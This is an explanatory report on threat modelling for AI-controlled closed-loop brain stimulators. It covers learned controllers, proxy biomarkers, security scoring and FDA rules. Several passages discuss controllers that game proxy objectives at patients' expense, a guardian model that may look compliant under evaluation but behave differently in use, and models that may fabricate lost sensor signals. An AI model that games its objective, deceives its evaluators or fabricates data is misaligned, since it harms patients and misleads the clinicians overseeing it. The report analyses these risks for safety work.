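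The learned controllers worked about as well as constant stimulation and used significantly less energy. Gao and colleagues judged them by beta activity, a test of slowness, tremor recorded by a wearable device and the patient's rating from 1 to 10. Only the beta signal was available at every step, while the other three measures were collected once, at the end of each session. A controller trained this way therefore receives frequent information about the biomarker and very little about the patient's opinion. The total reward also covers only a limited period, so it omits harms that emerge months later. Patients used the controllers only during clinic visits, so the study provides little evidence about how they would work in daily life.

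The newer controllers have mostly run on models of the brain:

- Gupta, Carter and colleagues (2026), in *Bandit Algorithms for Deep Brain Stimulation*, used a method that tries a set of options and shifts towards those that have paid off. On a computer model of the circuits involved in Parkinson's disease, it suppressed beta activity better than more complex learners and reduced stimulation power. It is also simple enough for a clinician to follow and adjust.
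- Ravivarapu, Bagwe and colleagues (2025), in *Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning Controller for Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson’s Disease*, added a model that predicts the reward, so that the controller relies less on live feedback. The controller then learns partly from a prediction of a proxy, which puts a second estimate between it and the patient.
- *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders* cites controllers that stimulated two brain regions together and improved tremor suppression by about 80%, in five simulated patients.

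*Real-time Bayesian optimization of deep brain stimulation for personalized cognitive control enhancement* describes a program that adjusted stimulation in six rats after each trial of a task to find the strength that gave the shortest reaction times. It found such a strength for every rat. Reaction time is a convenient proxy for cognitive control, but optimising it alone would also reward haste. In people with Parkinson's disease, stimulation has removed the useful pause before a difficult choice, and a controller that maximised speed would score that as an improvement.

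*Artificial Intelligence in Neurology* (Zahran, Fuqha and colleagues, 2026), a review of work up to July 2026, describes reinforcement learning for DBS as largely preclinical or simulation-based. None of the studies above ran a reinforcement-learning controller in a patient's home.

### How the proxy and welfare come apart

A biomarker can stop tracking the symptom it stands for. Beta activity falls when a person moves, so a controller that follows beta lowers stimulation during movement, which may be when a person with Parkinson's disease needs it most. *Differential modulation of movement speed with state-dependent deep brain stimulation* discusses this concern, along with systems that instead raise stimulation during movement. Researchers at UCSF have built a system that follows the brain signals accompanying each step and adjusts within fractions of a second. These signals are still a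 proxy, but they fit walking better. Krigel (2026), in *Brain Stimulation That Adapts to Parkinson’s Patients’ Every Step*, reports that the system helped improve walking and reduce falls.

Stimulation itself can also break the link between a biomarker and a symptom. Researchers often choose a biomarker because it rises and falls with the symptom in recordings, but a controller may lower the biomarker without relieving the symptom. In the example device, stimulation could improve the depression score by suppressing one of the signals used to calculate it, while the patient feels no better.

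*Superintelligence, Superintimate*, an essay published by MIT, warns that fatigue, changes in medication and ageing electrodes can shift conditions after training, and that a model may then produce a wrong output with high confidence. In a closed-loop stimulator, this could worsen tremor or destabilise mood. Software can also hide a failing sensor. Bhattacharjee, Pilkington and Farahany (2025), in *Fiduciary AI for the Future of Brain-Technology Interactions*, expect future models to fill in signals that a degrading sensor has lost, and ask when helpful repair becomes fabrication. If the example device did this, a depression score based partly on guesswork could look as complete on the psychiatrist's screen as one from a healthy lead.

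A controller that keeps learning can move away from the behaviour its makers tested. The MIT essay calls this "silent deviation from validated behavior", and notes that neither patient nor clinician can inspect why a deep network chose a particular stimulation. Some researchers nevertheless want learning to continue after surgery. *In-Vivo Training for Deep Brain Stimulation* (2025) describes a controller trained on a "brain-on-chip" model, using only biomarkers that can also be measured in a living brain, so that it could keep adjusting itself in the patient without further tuning by a neurologist. This would spare patients many clinic visits, but unless separate monitoring replaced those visits, no one independent of the controller would regularly check its results.

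Learning programs may also favor extreme settings. *Failure modes and mitigations for Bayesian optimization of neuromodulation parameters* simulated a common method that picks each new setting by balancing what it has learned against the need to explore. When changing the setting had only a small effect, as in most neurological and psychiatric uses, standard versions performed poorly and tested the edges of the allowed range too often. Corrected versions did substantially better. With an uncorrected version, the patient's safety would depend heavily on where someone had set the limits of that range.

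Finally, a system's owner can give it a commercial objective. Bhattacharjee and colleagues warn that a system built to maximise engagement might learn to nudge a user's moods or choices, and that the user might not notice. Suppose the company behind the example device finds that patients who open the app often are more likely to renew their subscriptions, and retrains the controller to increase app use. If patients open the app more when their mood dips in the evening, retraining could favour stimulation that allows the dip. This could happen without any engineer intending it, because retraining reinforces whatever increases app use.

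The scenario is invented, but at least one doctor has used stimulation for a goal unrelated to the patient's illness. Mind Hacks' *Erotic self-stimulation and brain implants* (2008) recounts how, in 1972, the psychiatrist Robert Heath used pleasurable stimulation to try to make a gay man have sex with a woman. The man had consented to the study. He had epilepsy and had been in hospital repeatedly for suicidal depression, but Heath measured success by the man's sexual behaviour.

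### When stimulation changes the person who reports

One remedy for a misleading biomarker is to ask the patient. Lampert and colleagues note that clinicians have no standard measure of success for optimising stimulation, so some teams let patients compare settings one after another. This reflects what each patient cares about, but the answers are hard to reproduce and a patient's needs change over time.

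Write access creates a further difficulty, because stimulation can alter the mood and judgement with which a patient assesses the stimulation. Suppose a patient rates their satisfaction under setting a. The rating, S(a), has three parts:

S(a) = W(a) + b(a) + e

Here e is random error and b(a) is how far the setting shifts the report from true welfare. Collecting more ratings averages out e but not b. Any drug that affects mood raises the same problem. A learning controller makes it worse because it searches for high ratings, and a large b produces them as well as a real improvement does.

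The following toy example has three abstract settings, with welfare and satisfaction on a scale from 0 to 10 and no random error.

| Setting | Biomarker improvement | True welfare (W) | Self-rated satisfaction (S) | Shift in the report (b = S − W) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 40% | 7 | 6 | −1 |
| Second | 60% | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| Third | 80% | 5 | 9 | +4 |

A controller that maximises either the biomarker or satisfaction picks the third setting. The second setting is best for the patient, so pursuing either objective leaves the patient's welfare at 5 instead of 8. Even the first setting, which scores lowest on both the biomarker and satisfaction, is better for the patient than the third.

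Combining the two measures does not help, because the third setting scores highest on both and therefore on any weighted average of them. Their agreement gives a reviewer weak confirmation when the same current has changed both.

A cautious trial could also miss the problem. The biomarker, satisfaction and welfare all rise between the first setting and the second, so researchers who tested only those two would conclude that both measures track welfare. The problem would appear only once the controller was allowed to try the third setting.

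A patient on the third setting might feel wonderful, sleep four hours a night, quarrel with their family and put their savings into a friend's business. The biomarker and the mood rating would both look excellent. Someone who lives with the patient would be more likely to see the harm.

The example assumes that welfare can differ from what the patient reports, and critics could fairly object that this gives doctors an excuse to overrule a happy patient. The objection is especially strong in psychiatry, because a good treatment for depression should raise satisfaction. Depression can also distort judgement, so a rating from before treatment isn't a neutral baseline. A jump in satisfaction after a change of setting therefore doesn't prove bias without support from evidence that the stimulation has not influenced, or has influenced less.

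### Patients who wanted more stimulation

Patients can want brain stimulation without benefiting from it. *Compulsive thalamic self-stimulation* (Portenoy et al., 1986) describes a 48-year-old woman with an electrode in her thalamus, a relay region deep in the brain. Doctors had implanted it to treat chronic pain, and she could adjust the stimulation herself. She discovered that it also produced erotic sensations.

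A passage quoted by Mind Hacks describes what followed. At the worst point, she stimulated herself throughout the day and neglected her hygiene and her family. An ulcer formed on the fingertip she used to turn the dial, and she often tampered with the device to get more from it. She continued despite episodes of abnormally fast heartbeat. In the last two years described, she used the device compulsively, was often anxious, felt detached from herself and was almost completely inactive.

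Portenoy and colleagues conclude that the case establishes a potential for addiction to DBS. A single case cannot show how often this happens, and most patients today have a much narrower range of control. For a threat model, the most useful detail is that the woman sometimes begged for someone to limit her access, then demanded the device back after a short break. A controller that measured success by how often she used the device would have registered her wish for stimulation but not her conflicting wish to limit it, and would have rated the treatment as extremely successful.

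Hours of use would be a poor measure of satisfaction, let alone of welfare, because frequent use does not prove pleasure. *Electrical Self-Stimulation of the Brain in Man*, a report on two patients, found that people will stimulate some brain regions at a high rate for reasons other than pleasure. According to *The Convergence Model of Brain Reward Circuitry*, some rats will keep pressing a lever that stimulates a reward pathway for 24 hours or more, until they drop from exhaustion.

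Milder versions occur in ordinary treatment. *Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation on the Lived Experience of Obsessive-Compulsive Disorder* reports interviews with 18 patients, seven of whom had hypomanic phases lasting about two days after a change of settings. Most of these seven enjoyed the phases and wished they had lasted longer, although two found their energy and high spirits a bit too much. If the example device retrained its controller on ratings from days like these, the controller would learn to reproduce the hypomanic phases.

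A 33-year-old patient in Germany asked for such a change directly. "How happy is too happy?", a 2012 paper by Synofzik, Schlaepfer and Fins, discusses his case, and the science writer Lone Frank retells it in Nautilus' *Can You Overdose on Happiness?*. He had severe obsessive-compulsive disorder and anxiety, and electrodes in a brain region central to reward. When his stimulator's battery needed changing, Synofzik tried several stimulation strengths while the man rated his happiness and anxiety out of 10.

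At one of the stronger settings, the patient's happiness reached 10 and his anxiety vanished. One step higher, he called the feeling "fantastic but a bit too much", and his anxiety rose to 7. The two men agreed on a weaker setting that left both his happiness and anxiety at roughly normal levels. The next day, he asked to go home with more stimulation because he felt he needed to be a "little happier" in the coming weeks, but Synofzik refused.

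A controller that maximised happiness or minimised anxiety would not have chosen the setting they agreed on. Synofzik refused to go higher because he thought a person should leave room for natural swings of mood, which neither rating captured. The case does not prove him right, since nobody tested how the man would have fared with more stimulation. The man later stopped coming to checkups. The three researchers did not think raising happiness this way was necessarily unethical. They objected that it came at considerable cost and had not been shown to benefit people, and they held that doctors need not exceed established therapeutic levels just because a patient asks.

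Specialists disagree about how common such requests would be. Helen Mayberg, who helped pioneer DBS for depression, told Frank that stimulating the reward system would produce patients who "demand more and more current". Schlaepfer said his group, which treats depression by stimulating part of that system, had never seen hypomania in those patients. The disagreement matters for the example device because its designers must choose where to place the stimulating lead before they know how patients will respond.

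### A valid certificate and a failing decoder

Developers might hope to prove mathematically that a learned controller is safe. Bindra's *When Certificates Fail*, dated July 2026, shows how little one kind of proof can guarantee. It examines decoders and defines three ways in which these models can meet a specification and still fail the user:

- Verification insufficiency: a formal certificate holds for every disturbance up to a given size, yet the decoder gives wrong answers under disturbances of that size.
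- Proxy-fidelity divergence: training improves the decoder's score on its task but damages, or fails to improve, how well it preserves the underlying brain signal.
- Latent information exfiltration: someone can recover a private attribute, such as the user's identity, from the decoder's internal representation far more often than chance would allow.

The certificate is based on an inequality. If the input changes by no more than ε, the output changes by no more than L × ε, where L is a constant calculated from the network. Bindra tested the certificate's practical value on public scalp recordings from nine people imagining four kinds of movement. The decoder trained on one session from each person and classified another. It was right 59.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing.

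Bindra then altered the signals slightly, with changes designed to cause mistakes. At a moderate level of disturbance, accuracy fell by 25.7 percentage points, to about 34%, but the certificate remained valid for all nine people.

Both results can be true because the certificate only bounds how far the output moves, and an answer changes as soon as the output crosses a boundary between two classes. L was so large that, by Bindra's calculation, the bound could not protect any correct answers from any disturbance tested. Bindra acknowledges that a tighter bound might do better. Two older types of decoder lost 24.4 and 33.5 points under the same test, so the fragility is not limited to neural networks. But Bindra did not certify those decoders, so the paper's claim that the gap is "architecture-independent" is too strong.

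The decoder's accuracy also fell sharply without any calculated attack. It dropped by 31.9 points with noise in the upper beta range at the highest level tested, and by up to 28.7 points when recording channels were lost. A worn electrode or a restless patient might cause roughly these disturbances, although Bindra added them after the signals had been cleaned up, which makes them simpler than real interference.

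In the test of signal fidelity, training the decoder to reproduce the signal's shape over time made the shape more accurate but distorted the strength of the signal's frequencies. Training it to preserve the frequencies had the opposite effect. The choice of training objective therefore determines which information the decoder preserves. If a stimulator uses a band of frequencies as its biomarker, a decoder that reproduces the signal's shape well could still be a bad basis for treatment.

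For the privacy test, Bindra used recordings from 15 people and a model trained to recognise emotions. A simple classifier identified the person from the model's internal representation 48.1% of the time, compared with 6.7% by chance, in a session that neither the classifier nor the model had trained on. When Bindra shuffled the identity labels, the success rate dropped to chance. Removing the most revealing parts of the representation lowered the identification rate by about 18 percentage points without making emotion recognition less accurate. Bindra ran this test with only three random starting points and treats the result as directional evidence.

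Bindra tested decoders that read signals from the scalp. The study included no stimulators, no implanted electrodes, and no model that kept learning during use, so its figures can't be used to estimate how often a stimulator's controller would fail. The reasoning about certificates still applies to stimulators, though. A proof that the current can never change by more than a fixed amount would not show that the current suits the patient.

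### A fiduciary duty to the user

Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose that AI models that interpret brain activity and act on it should meet the legal standard for fiduciaries. A fiduciary, such as a doctor or solicitor, must act in the interests of a person who depends on them and cannot easily check their work. Users cannot see how such a model reads their signals or intervene in decisions that take milliseconds, and they are not aware of some of the signals.

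The proposal sets out three duties. Loyalty means putting the user's welfare above profit and the interests of third parties, and disclosing anything that might compromise that priority. Care covers competent design, testing and monitoring, and support for the user's ability to make informed decisions. Confidentiality means exposing as little brain data as possible and sharing it only on agreed terms.

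Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest using two models to build these duties into a product. One interprets brain signals and proposes actions. The other, a "guardian", checks each proposed action against written rules and can block it. Experts in ethics, medicine and law would train the guardian by rating its decisions in simulated cases, and it could also learn from how human fiduciaries behave. Independent review boards, enforceable legal standards and changes to company governance would supplement the software.

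Bhattacharjee and colleagues recognise several difficulties. A guardian trained on expert ratings may learn to look compliant during evaluation and behave differently in use, in which case it too would be pursuing a proxy that differs from welfare. Developers under financial pressure can weaken their own safeguards. Someone must also define the user's best interest without unduly restricting the user's freedom. The paper suggests letting users overrule the system, which works well when the system only reads signals. When the system can also stimulate the brain, the stimulation may produce the wish to overrule, as it may have produced the woman's demands for her stimulator.

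Implants also have little computing power. Gao and colleagues had to compress their controllers to fit, and a guardian that judged every pulse would need some of the same capacity. The guardian might have to run outside the body, or check only new versions of the controller before release and rely on fixed limits to constrain individual pulses.

A legal duty of loyalty could still be useful before anyone defines welfare, because a conflict of interest is easier to identify than a person's best interest. Under such a duty, the company behind the example device would have to disclose what its retraining process maximises. If the process maximised app use, a regulator could find a breach without proving that any patient's mood had worsened.

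## Ranking the threats

A hacked cloud server, a partner who has the patient's phone and a badly chosen training objective can all harm the same patient. Preventing each one takes different work, and a manufacturer has limited staff, testing time and battery power. Ranking the threats helps it decide where to use them. Security engineers compare weaknesses using a standard score designed for computer systems in general, which leaves out some of what matters most in a brain implant.

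### How engineers score a weakness

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a security weakness from 0 to 10. FIRST, an international association of security teams, maintains it. According to FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System*, the base score reflects features of a weakness that stay constant over time and assumes a reasonable worst case across the settings where people use the product. Other metrics can adjust the score for current threats or one organisation's circumstances.

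The 2023 weakness in Medtronic's InterStim and Micro Clinician apps, which could reset the apps' password to a default, has a CVSS version 3 base score of 6.4. CISA published the ratings behind the score, and version 3 assigns each rating a number, so anyone can check the arithmetic.

| What the analyst rates | CISA's rating | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Access the attacker needs | Physical | 0.20 |
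| Difficulty of the attack | Low | 0.77 |
| Account the attacker needs | None | 0.85 |
| Help needed from another user | None | 0.85 |
| Loss of confidentiality | Low | 0.22 |
| Loss of integrity | High | 0.56 |
| Loss of availability | High | 0.56 |

An eighth rating records whether the weakness can affect other systems, and determines which version of the formula applies. Here it cannot, so the score is the sum of two parts:

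Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − 0.22) × (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0.56)] ≈ 5.45

Exploitability = 8.22 × 0.20 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 ≈ 0.91

The sum is just under 6.37, which the rules round up to 6.4. The impact part is close to its maximum of about 5.9. The exploitability part is well below its maximum of 3.9 only because an attacker would have to be holding the clinic's programmer. If someone could exploit the same weakness from within Bluetooth range, the score would be 8.3, and over the internet it would be 9.4.

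FIRST dropped this formula in version 4.0. The *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that FIRST instead sorted about 15 million possible combinations of ratings into 270 groups of similar severity. The guide also warns that the base score measures "Severity, not Risk", so a score of 6.4 doesn't estimate how likely an attack is.

### What the score leaves out

InterStim treats bladder and bowel problems by stimulating a nerve near the base of the spine. If the same password fault affected the programmer for the example device, an analyst would choose the same ratings and get the same score of 6.4, even though an intruder could then change a patient's mood.

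The score would also stay the same if the intruder could override the limits on stimulation, because CISA had already given integrity and availability the highest rating. In the InterStim case those limits held, which made the weakness much less dangerous.

CVSS has no rating for lasting change to the brain. A clinician can restore an implant's settings, just as an administrator can restore a hacked server from a backup, but months of stimulation may already have altered the brain, as the remodelling of nerve fibres in monkeys suggests. Version 4.0 has an optional rating for how well a system recovers, but it doesn't cover the person attached to the system.

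CVSS also omits effects on judgement. Its integrity rating covers data and software, so it does not count a bad decision that the patient makes under altered stimulation. Version 4.0 lets an analyst record that a weakness could injure someone, but that rating does not distinguish a burn from a manic episode.

The base score also does not reflect whether the victim can notice the attack. The first closed-loop patient in San Francisco could not feel the stimulation that changed her mood. Harm that nobody notices lasts longer, so two attacks with the same daily effect can do very different amounts of total damage.

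CVSS scores only vulnerabilities, which is its largest gap for a closed-loop device. A controller with a misaligned objective has no vulnerability for an analyst to rate, so a manufacturer that ranked its work by CVSS would leave that problem off the list.

### Scores designed for neural devices

Kevin Qi's proposed Neural Impact Scoring System (NISS) would extend CVSS version 4.0 to fill some of these gaps. It adds five measures: biological impact, cognitive integrity, violation of consent, reversibility, and neuroplasticity (lasting change in how the brain is wired). Qi also lists 102 attack techniques and links them to 15 psychiatric diagnoses. About three-quarters of the techniques have a confirmed or probable counterpart in treatment, which fits the view that harmful and helpful stimulation often differ only in degree.

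Qi reports that 94.4% of the techniques need measures that CVSS cannot express. The figure cannot be exact, because 96 of the 102 techniques would be 94.1% and 97 would be 95.1%. It is also weak evidence for the new measures, because Qi drew up both the list of techniques and the measures.

No outside group appears to have validated NISS. Qi designed it to follow FIRST's rules for extensions, but that does not mean FIRST endorses it. Several clinicians and engineers could test it by scoring the same weaknesses independently and seeing whether they agree. Researchers could then check whether the scores match the severity and duration of side effects that doctors have recorded in patients. Until someone does this, the five measures work better as a checklist than as numbers to add up.

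The *Artificial Intelligence Vulnerability Scoring System*, a proposal from the software-security foundation OWASP, also calls traditional scoring systems like CVSS insufficient for AI because of problems such as inputs designed to mislead a model. It focuses on large language models and cloud services, so it would suit the example device's retraining service better than its electrodes.

### The average patient and the worst case

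A severity score needs a companion that deals with likelihood. Schroder and colleagues tried to supply one for brain implants by modelling an average case: a typical patient with a modern wireless implant, facing mainly low-skilled attackers who take whatever opportunity they find. They sort threats by the four kinds of access in CVSS:

- Physical: the attacker handles the vulnerable part itself.
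- Local: the attacker uses a device connected directly to the implant, such as the patient's phone.
- Adjacent: the attacker is on the same local network.
- Network: the attacker could be anywhere in the world.

Schroder and colleagues conclude that implants are at greater risk of remote attack than of physical compromise. They advise manufacturers to address adjacent and network threats first if an implant can connect to a network, and local threats first if it can only communicate locally.

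This conclusion comes from an assumption, not data. Schroder and colleagues chose not to examine physical threats closely because an implant is hard to reach. In the abstract they promise to predict how likely each category of threat is, but their tables list only the access each threat needs, whether it is unique to brain implants and whether AI makes it worse. One table has a "yes" for AI beside all seven consequences, which does not help rank them. Elsewhere they call misleading inputs to machine-learning models "the primary risk", so they give two different answers about which threat ranks first.

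Ruling out physical access is reasonable for the implant but not for the equipment around it. The weaknesses in Medtronic's N'Vision programmer, its clinician apps and its home monitors all required someone to handle the equipment, so a threat model that excluded physical access would have missed them. This is a small sample, though, and researchers may find it easier to examine hardware they can buy.

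An average-case threat model also becomes outdated. Schroder and colleagues note that implants run for 12 to 15 years without physical access. An attack that requires an expert today may require only a downloaded tool by the end of that period.

The FDA takes a more cautious approach in *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026), its guidance for manufacturers. It holds that nobody can calculate the likelihood of a security incident from past data or modelling, and recommends judging exploitability instead, meaning how easily someone could make use of a weakness. A manufacturer can assume the worst case and add suitable controls, or justify a more moderate assessment that covers the product's whole life. One cautious assumption the FDA suggests is that hospital networks are hostile.

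If planners assume the worst case, in which every attacker is a state with unlimited money, almost every threat becomes severe and the ranking no longer helps them set priorities. The strong defences this calls for also use battery power and can lock out a doctor in an emergency. A sensible compromise is to assume the worst case for parts such as the hardware and the update process, where a mistake would be hard to correct after surgery or could affect every patient at once. The average case is more useful for problems that a clinic can find and fix one patient at a time.

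### Easier ways to influence someone

In some of the most alarming scenarios, an adversary wants to change what people believe or do. Such an adversary would compare an implant with the alternatives, and in 2026 a chatbot is the obvious one.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with skilled human persuaders in almost 19,000 text conversations. Participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, chatted for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Elite debaters, who had chosen the topics and prepared for hours, moved opinions 8.3 points more than a neutral chat did. AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did.

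AI also changed what people did with their money. In the final experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to charity. Talking to professional canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p, and talking to AI raised it by about 21p. The canvassers were paid £140 an hour, an expense that a campaign using AI would avoid.

Most of the effect faded. Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the shift in opinion due to AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The effect on donations was no longer detectable after about four and a half months.

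Participants in those experiments had agreed to a conversation and could see that someone was trying to persuade them. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested hidden persuasion on 3,160 people. For eight weeks, one group used a chatbot that quietly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point, compared with 21 points for a single openly persuasive conversation. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force anyone into such a conversation.

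Reaching people is a large part of persuading them. Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, separate persuasion into two steps, in which a person receives a message and then accepts it. Chatbots could reach a huge audience, since hundreds of millions of people talk to them every week (Hackenburg and colleagues). US campaigns are also experimenting with AI text messages, sometimes to persuade voters, according to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026). But Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, finds no evidence so far that AI persuasion is working outside studies.

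An adversary who hijacks brain implants can affect only people who have a suitable device, and would usually need more skill and access than it takes to run a chatbot. The effects would also be too crude for most political or commercial aims, which depend on people holding specific opinions.

An adversary can use an implant to force an effect on someone who would never agree to a conversation, and that person has no argument to rebut. Even in a conversation, arguing back can be hard. Participants in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues were largely unable to tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones. But *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) found that a warning showing people a chatbot's persuasive aim and exact instructions made the chatbot less persuasive on all 60 policies tested. A warning about stimulation would not weaken the current, though it might lead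 a patient to call the clinic.

An attack meant to change a patient's vote should rank near the bottom, because talking to the patient would be easier and more precise. An attack meant to frighten, incapacitate or impair one particular person should rank higher, because few conversations could do that reliably. Other adversaries' alternatives matter too. An abusive partner who already has the patient's phone, for example, may find the implant easier to use than any alternative.

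The company behind the example device controls both an app that talks to the patient and a current that affects the patient's mood, so it could offer an upgrade just after stimulation had made the patient more confident. No experiment has tested this combination, but a threat model that handled the app and the stimulator separately would leave it out.

### What a US submission must contain

US law requires manufacturers to address security before they can sell many connected devices. Section 524B of the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, which appears in the U.S. Code as *Ensuring cybersecurity of devices*, took effect in March 2023. It covers any "cyber device", which means a device that contains software, can connect to the internet and has features that could be vulnerable to attack. Anyone applying to market one must:

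- submit a plan for finding and dealing with weaknesses after the device goes on sale, including a process for outsiders to report them;
- design and maintain processes that give reasonable assurance of security, and release updates, with urgent ones for critical weaknesses that could cause uncontrolled risks;
- provide a list of the software components in the device, including commercial and open-source ones.

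The FDA interprets the definition broadly and counts Bluetooth, magnetic links and USB ports as ways to connect to the internet, whether or not the manufacturer intended such a connection. Under this reading, the example device's generator would qualify even if it could communicate only with the phone beside it.

The law applies when a manufacturer submits an application, so it does not automatically cover implants that patients already have. If the manufacturer later needs approval to change an older device, the requirements apply to that submission.

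The FDA's current guidance on what it expects dates from February 2026 and replaced a version from June 2025. RAPS reports that some of the revisions brought it into line with new quality management rules, which had come into force two days earlier. Unlike section 524B, the guidance is not binding, but a manufacturer that departs from it must still meet the legal requirements another way.

The FDA recommends that a submission include a threat model covering the whole system, from the supply chain and manufacturing to updates and disposal. The manufacturer should state its assumptions, explain how it scored each risk before and after adding protections, and define which remaining risks it considers acceptable. The FDA does not prescribe one scoring method. It asks for test reports that show how independent the testers were from the device's designers.

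The guidance gives the example of a simple thermometer, which needs little security if it has no connections. If the same thermometer supplies readings to a safety-critical control loop, the risk is greater and the manufacturer should do more to secure it. Similarly, a sensing lead poses a greater risk and needs more security once its signal controls stimulation, as in a closed-loop system.

The guidance treats security and safety as separate assessments that inform each other. The security assessment covers how someone could exploit a weakness, and the safety assessment also covers faults that involve no attacker. Under *Postmarket Management of Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2016), the FDA judges a weakness in a device already on sale by how likely someone is to exploit it, how it could affect the device's safety and essential performance, and how severely it could harm patients.

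The two assessments can both miss a misaligned objective. The FDA lists algorithm changes that leave the software's structure and connections the same as unlikely to affect cybersecurity. Retraining a controller that stimulates the brain to treat depression could fit that description, even if it changed every decision about when to stimulate. Reviewers would have to catch the problem under separate rules on updating learned models.

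### Six threats to the example device

The ranking below is based on how many patients one failure could harm, how easily it could happen, and how long it could stay hidden. It has no numerical scores because nobody has reliable probabilities for most of the threats, and a precise total would hide that uncertainty.

This ranking also depends on two assumptions: that the generator rejects commands from unknown equipment, and that a routine controller update cannot change the limits the psychiatrist has set.

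| Rank | Threat | Adversary | Patients one failure could harm | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retraining rewards better scores that leave patients worse off | None | All who share the controller | Family or friends |
| 2 | Someone tampers with an update before release | Insider, criminal or state | All who receive it | The manufacturer, if it checks independently |
| 3 | A worn lead or body movement corrupts the depression score | None | One | The psychiatrist, if signal quality is visible |
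| 4 | Someone at home misuses the patient's phone | Partner, relative or carer | One | The patient, who may be afraid to report it |
| 5 | A dead battery or broken part stops stimulation | None | One | The patient, through the app or returning symptoms |
| 6 | A stranger takes control by radio | Stranger | One | Possibly nobody |

The misaligned objective ranks first because it can cause harm without an intruder or a fault. The device retrains its controller every few weeks, and each retraining could introduce the problem. Stimulation would stay within its limits and the patient's scores would look good, so the harm could stay hidden for a long time. There is no recorded case in a patient, since no approved device works this way. But the conditions for one exist, because people with implants have enjoyed hypomanic phases and asked for more stimulation.

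The choice for second place is harder to justify. A tampered update would require a skilled attacker or a corrupt employee, and there is no public record of a tampered update reaching a neurostimulator. The number of patients it could affect is not enough to rank it, because its likelihood also matters. If 10,000 people have the device and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of harm from a sensor fault, the fault will harm an average of ten patients a year. A tampered update that harmed all 10,000 would produce the same average if it happened once in a thousand years.

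The tampered update still ranks above the sensor fault because it would harm many people at once. A clinic can see ten patients over a year, but no health service could quickly examine 10,000 people whose implants all changed overnight. A reviewer who considers such an attack much rarer than once in a thousand years could reasonably swap the two. If updates can rewrite the stimulation limits, the tampered update should move to first place.

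Sensor faults come third because they can happen without an adversary and can look like a change in the illness. The blogger whose adaptive implant kept dropping to its lowest setting described a similar problem. The harm is usually limited to one patient, and a clinician who can see the raw signal has a good chance of finding the cause.

Misuse at home takes no technical skill, and an assault using an insulin pump shows that it can happen. This threat ranks below sensor faults because it requires a person who intends harm, whereas every patient has a lead that can wear out. It should rank first for a patient who lives with an abuser, and a psychiatrist could ask about abuse before surgery.

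A sudden loss of stimulation can cause a life-threatening relapse of severe depression. This threat ranks fifth mainly because it is the easiest of the six to detect. The app can show that the device has stopped, and the manufacturer can predict roughly when a battery will run out. Someone who gives more weight to severity than to concealment might rank it third.

An attack by a stranger with a radio ranks last, although researchers have shown on a real neurostimulator that it is possible. The stranger would have to get past the generator's checks, be near the patient and have a reason to harm them, and could affect only one person at a time. This threat would rank much higher if the generator accepted commands from anyone, as some wearable stimulators have done.

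Ranking by CVSS would almost reverse this order. The three threats without an adversary would have no score. If a flaw that let a stranger take control by radio had the same impact as the InterStim weakness, it would score 8.3 and probably rank near the top.

Some low-ranked threats should be addressed before higher-ranked ones because they are easy to prevent. Before the first operation, a manufacturer can build in a check on who is sending commands, but adding one later may require a clinic visit or surgery for every patient. The FDA also expects known weaknesses to become easier to exploit as a device ages. The generator should therefore have that check from the start, even though the threat it prevents ranks last.

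## Detecting harmful stimulation

A threat model should state what evidence would reveal each threat. The table compares five sources of evidence for a hijacked device and for a controller that nobody has tampered with but that has a misaligned objective.

| Source | Hijacked device | Misaligned controller |
|---|---|---|
| Command records | Reveal commands from unknown equipment; miss commands sent with stolen or borrowed credentials | Miss it, because every command is genuine |
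| Check of delivered current | Reveals current that differs from the command; misses a harmful command carried out exactly | Misses it, because the device delivers what the controller chose |
| Monitoring of brain signals | May reveal a sudden change; can miss a slow one | May reveal it, if the monitor follows a signal the controller does not optimise |
| Clinical review | Can reveal the effect on the patient, often late; may mistake it for illness | The same, but good scores may reassure the clinician |
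| Patient and family | Often notice sudden or unpleasant changes | The patient may welcome the change; relatives may see the harm |

### Command records and delivered current

An intruder who controls the device may be able to edit a simple log of setting changes and their times. A signed record is harder to falsify. The sender attaches a digital signature to each command, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce, and the implant stores both. An investigator can later check which key authorised a change and whether anyone has altered the entry. If each entry also includes a code computed from the previous one, the investigator can detect a missing entry. Bagley and colleagues recommend signatures for firmware, and manufacturers could extend them to individual commands.

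A signature shows which key was used, but not who used it or why. The record will look normal if an abusive partner uses the patient's unlocked phone, an AI agent uses the clinic's account, or the controller has a misaligned objective. A doctor who already suspects a problem can still use the record to compare when stimulation changed with when the patient's sleep or spending changed.

An implant can also measure the current it delivers and compare it with the command. A circuit separate from the controller should do this, since compromised software could report a false match. The check can reveal a broken lead, a faulty generator or firmware that records one setting while delivering another, but it cannot show whether the command was appropriate.

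The survey *Security in Brain-Computer Interfaces* (2019) describes a proposal for software inside the implant that would notify the user of unusual stimulation settings, or of missing treatment during a seizure. This suits a device whose settings rarely change. A learned controller changes them constantly, so the software would have to learn what is usual from the controller's past behaviour. It would then detect a sudden jump, but it could come to treat the results of a slow drift as usual.

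### Monitoring brain signals

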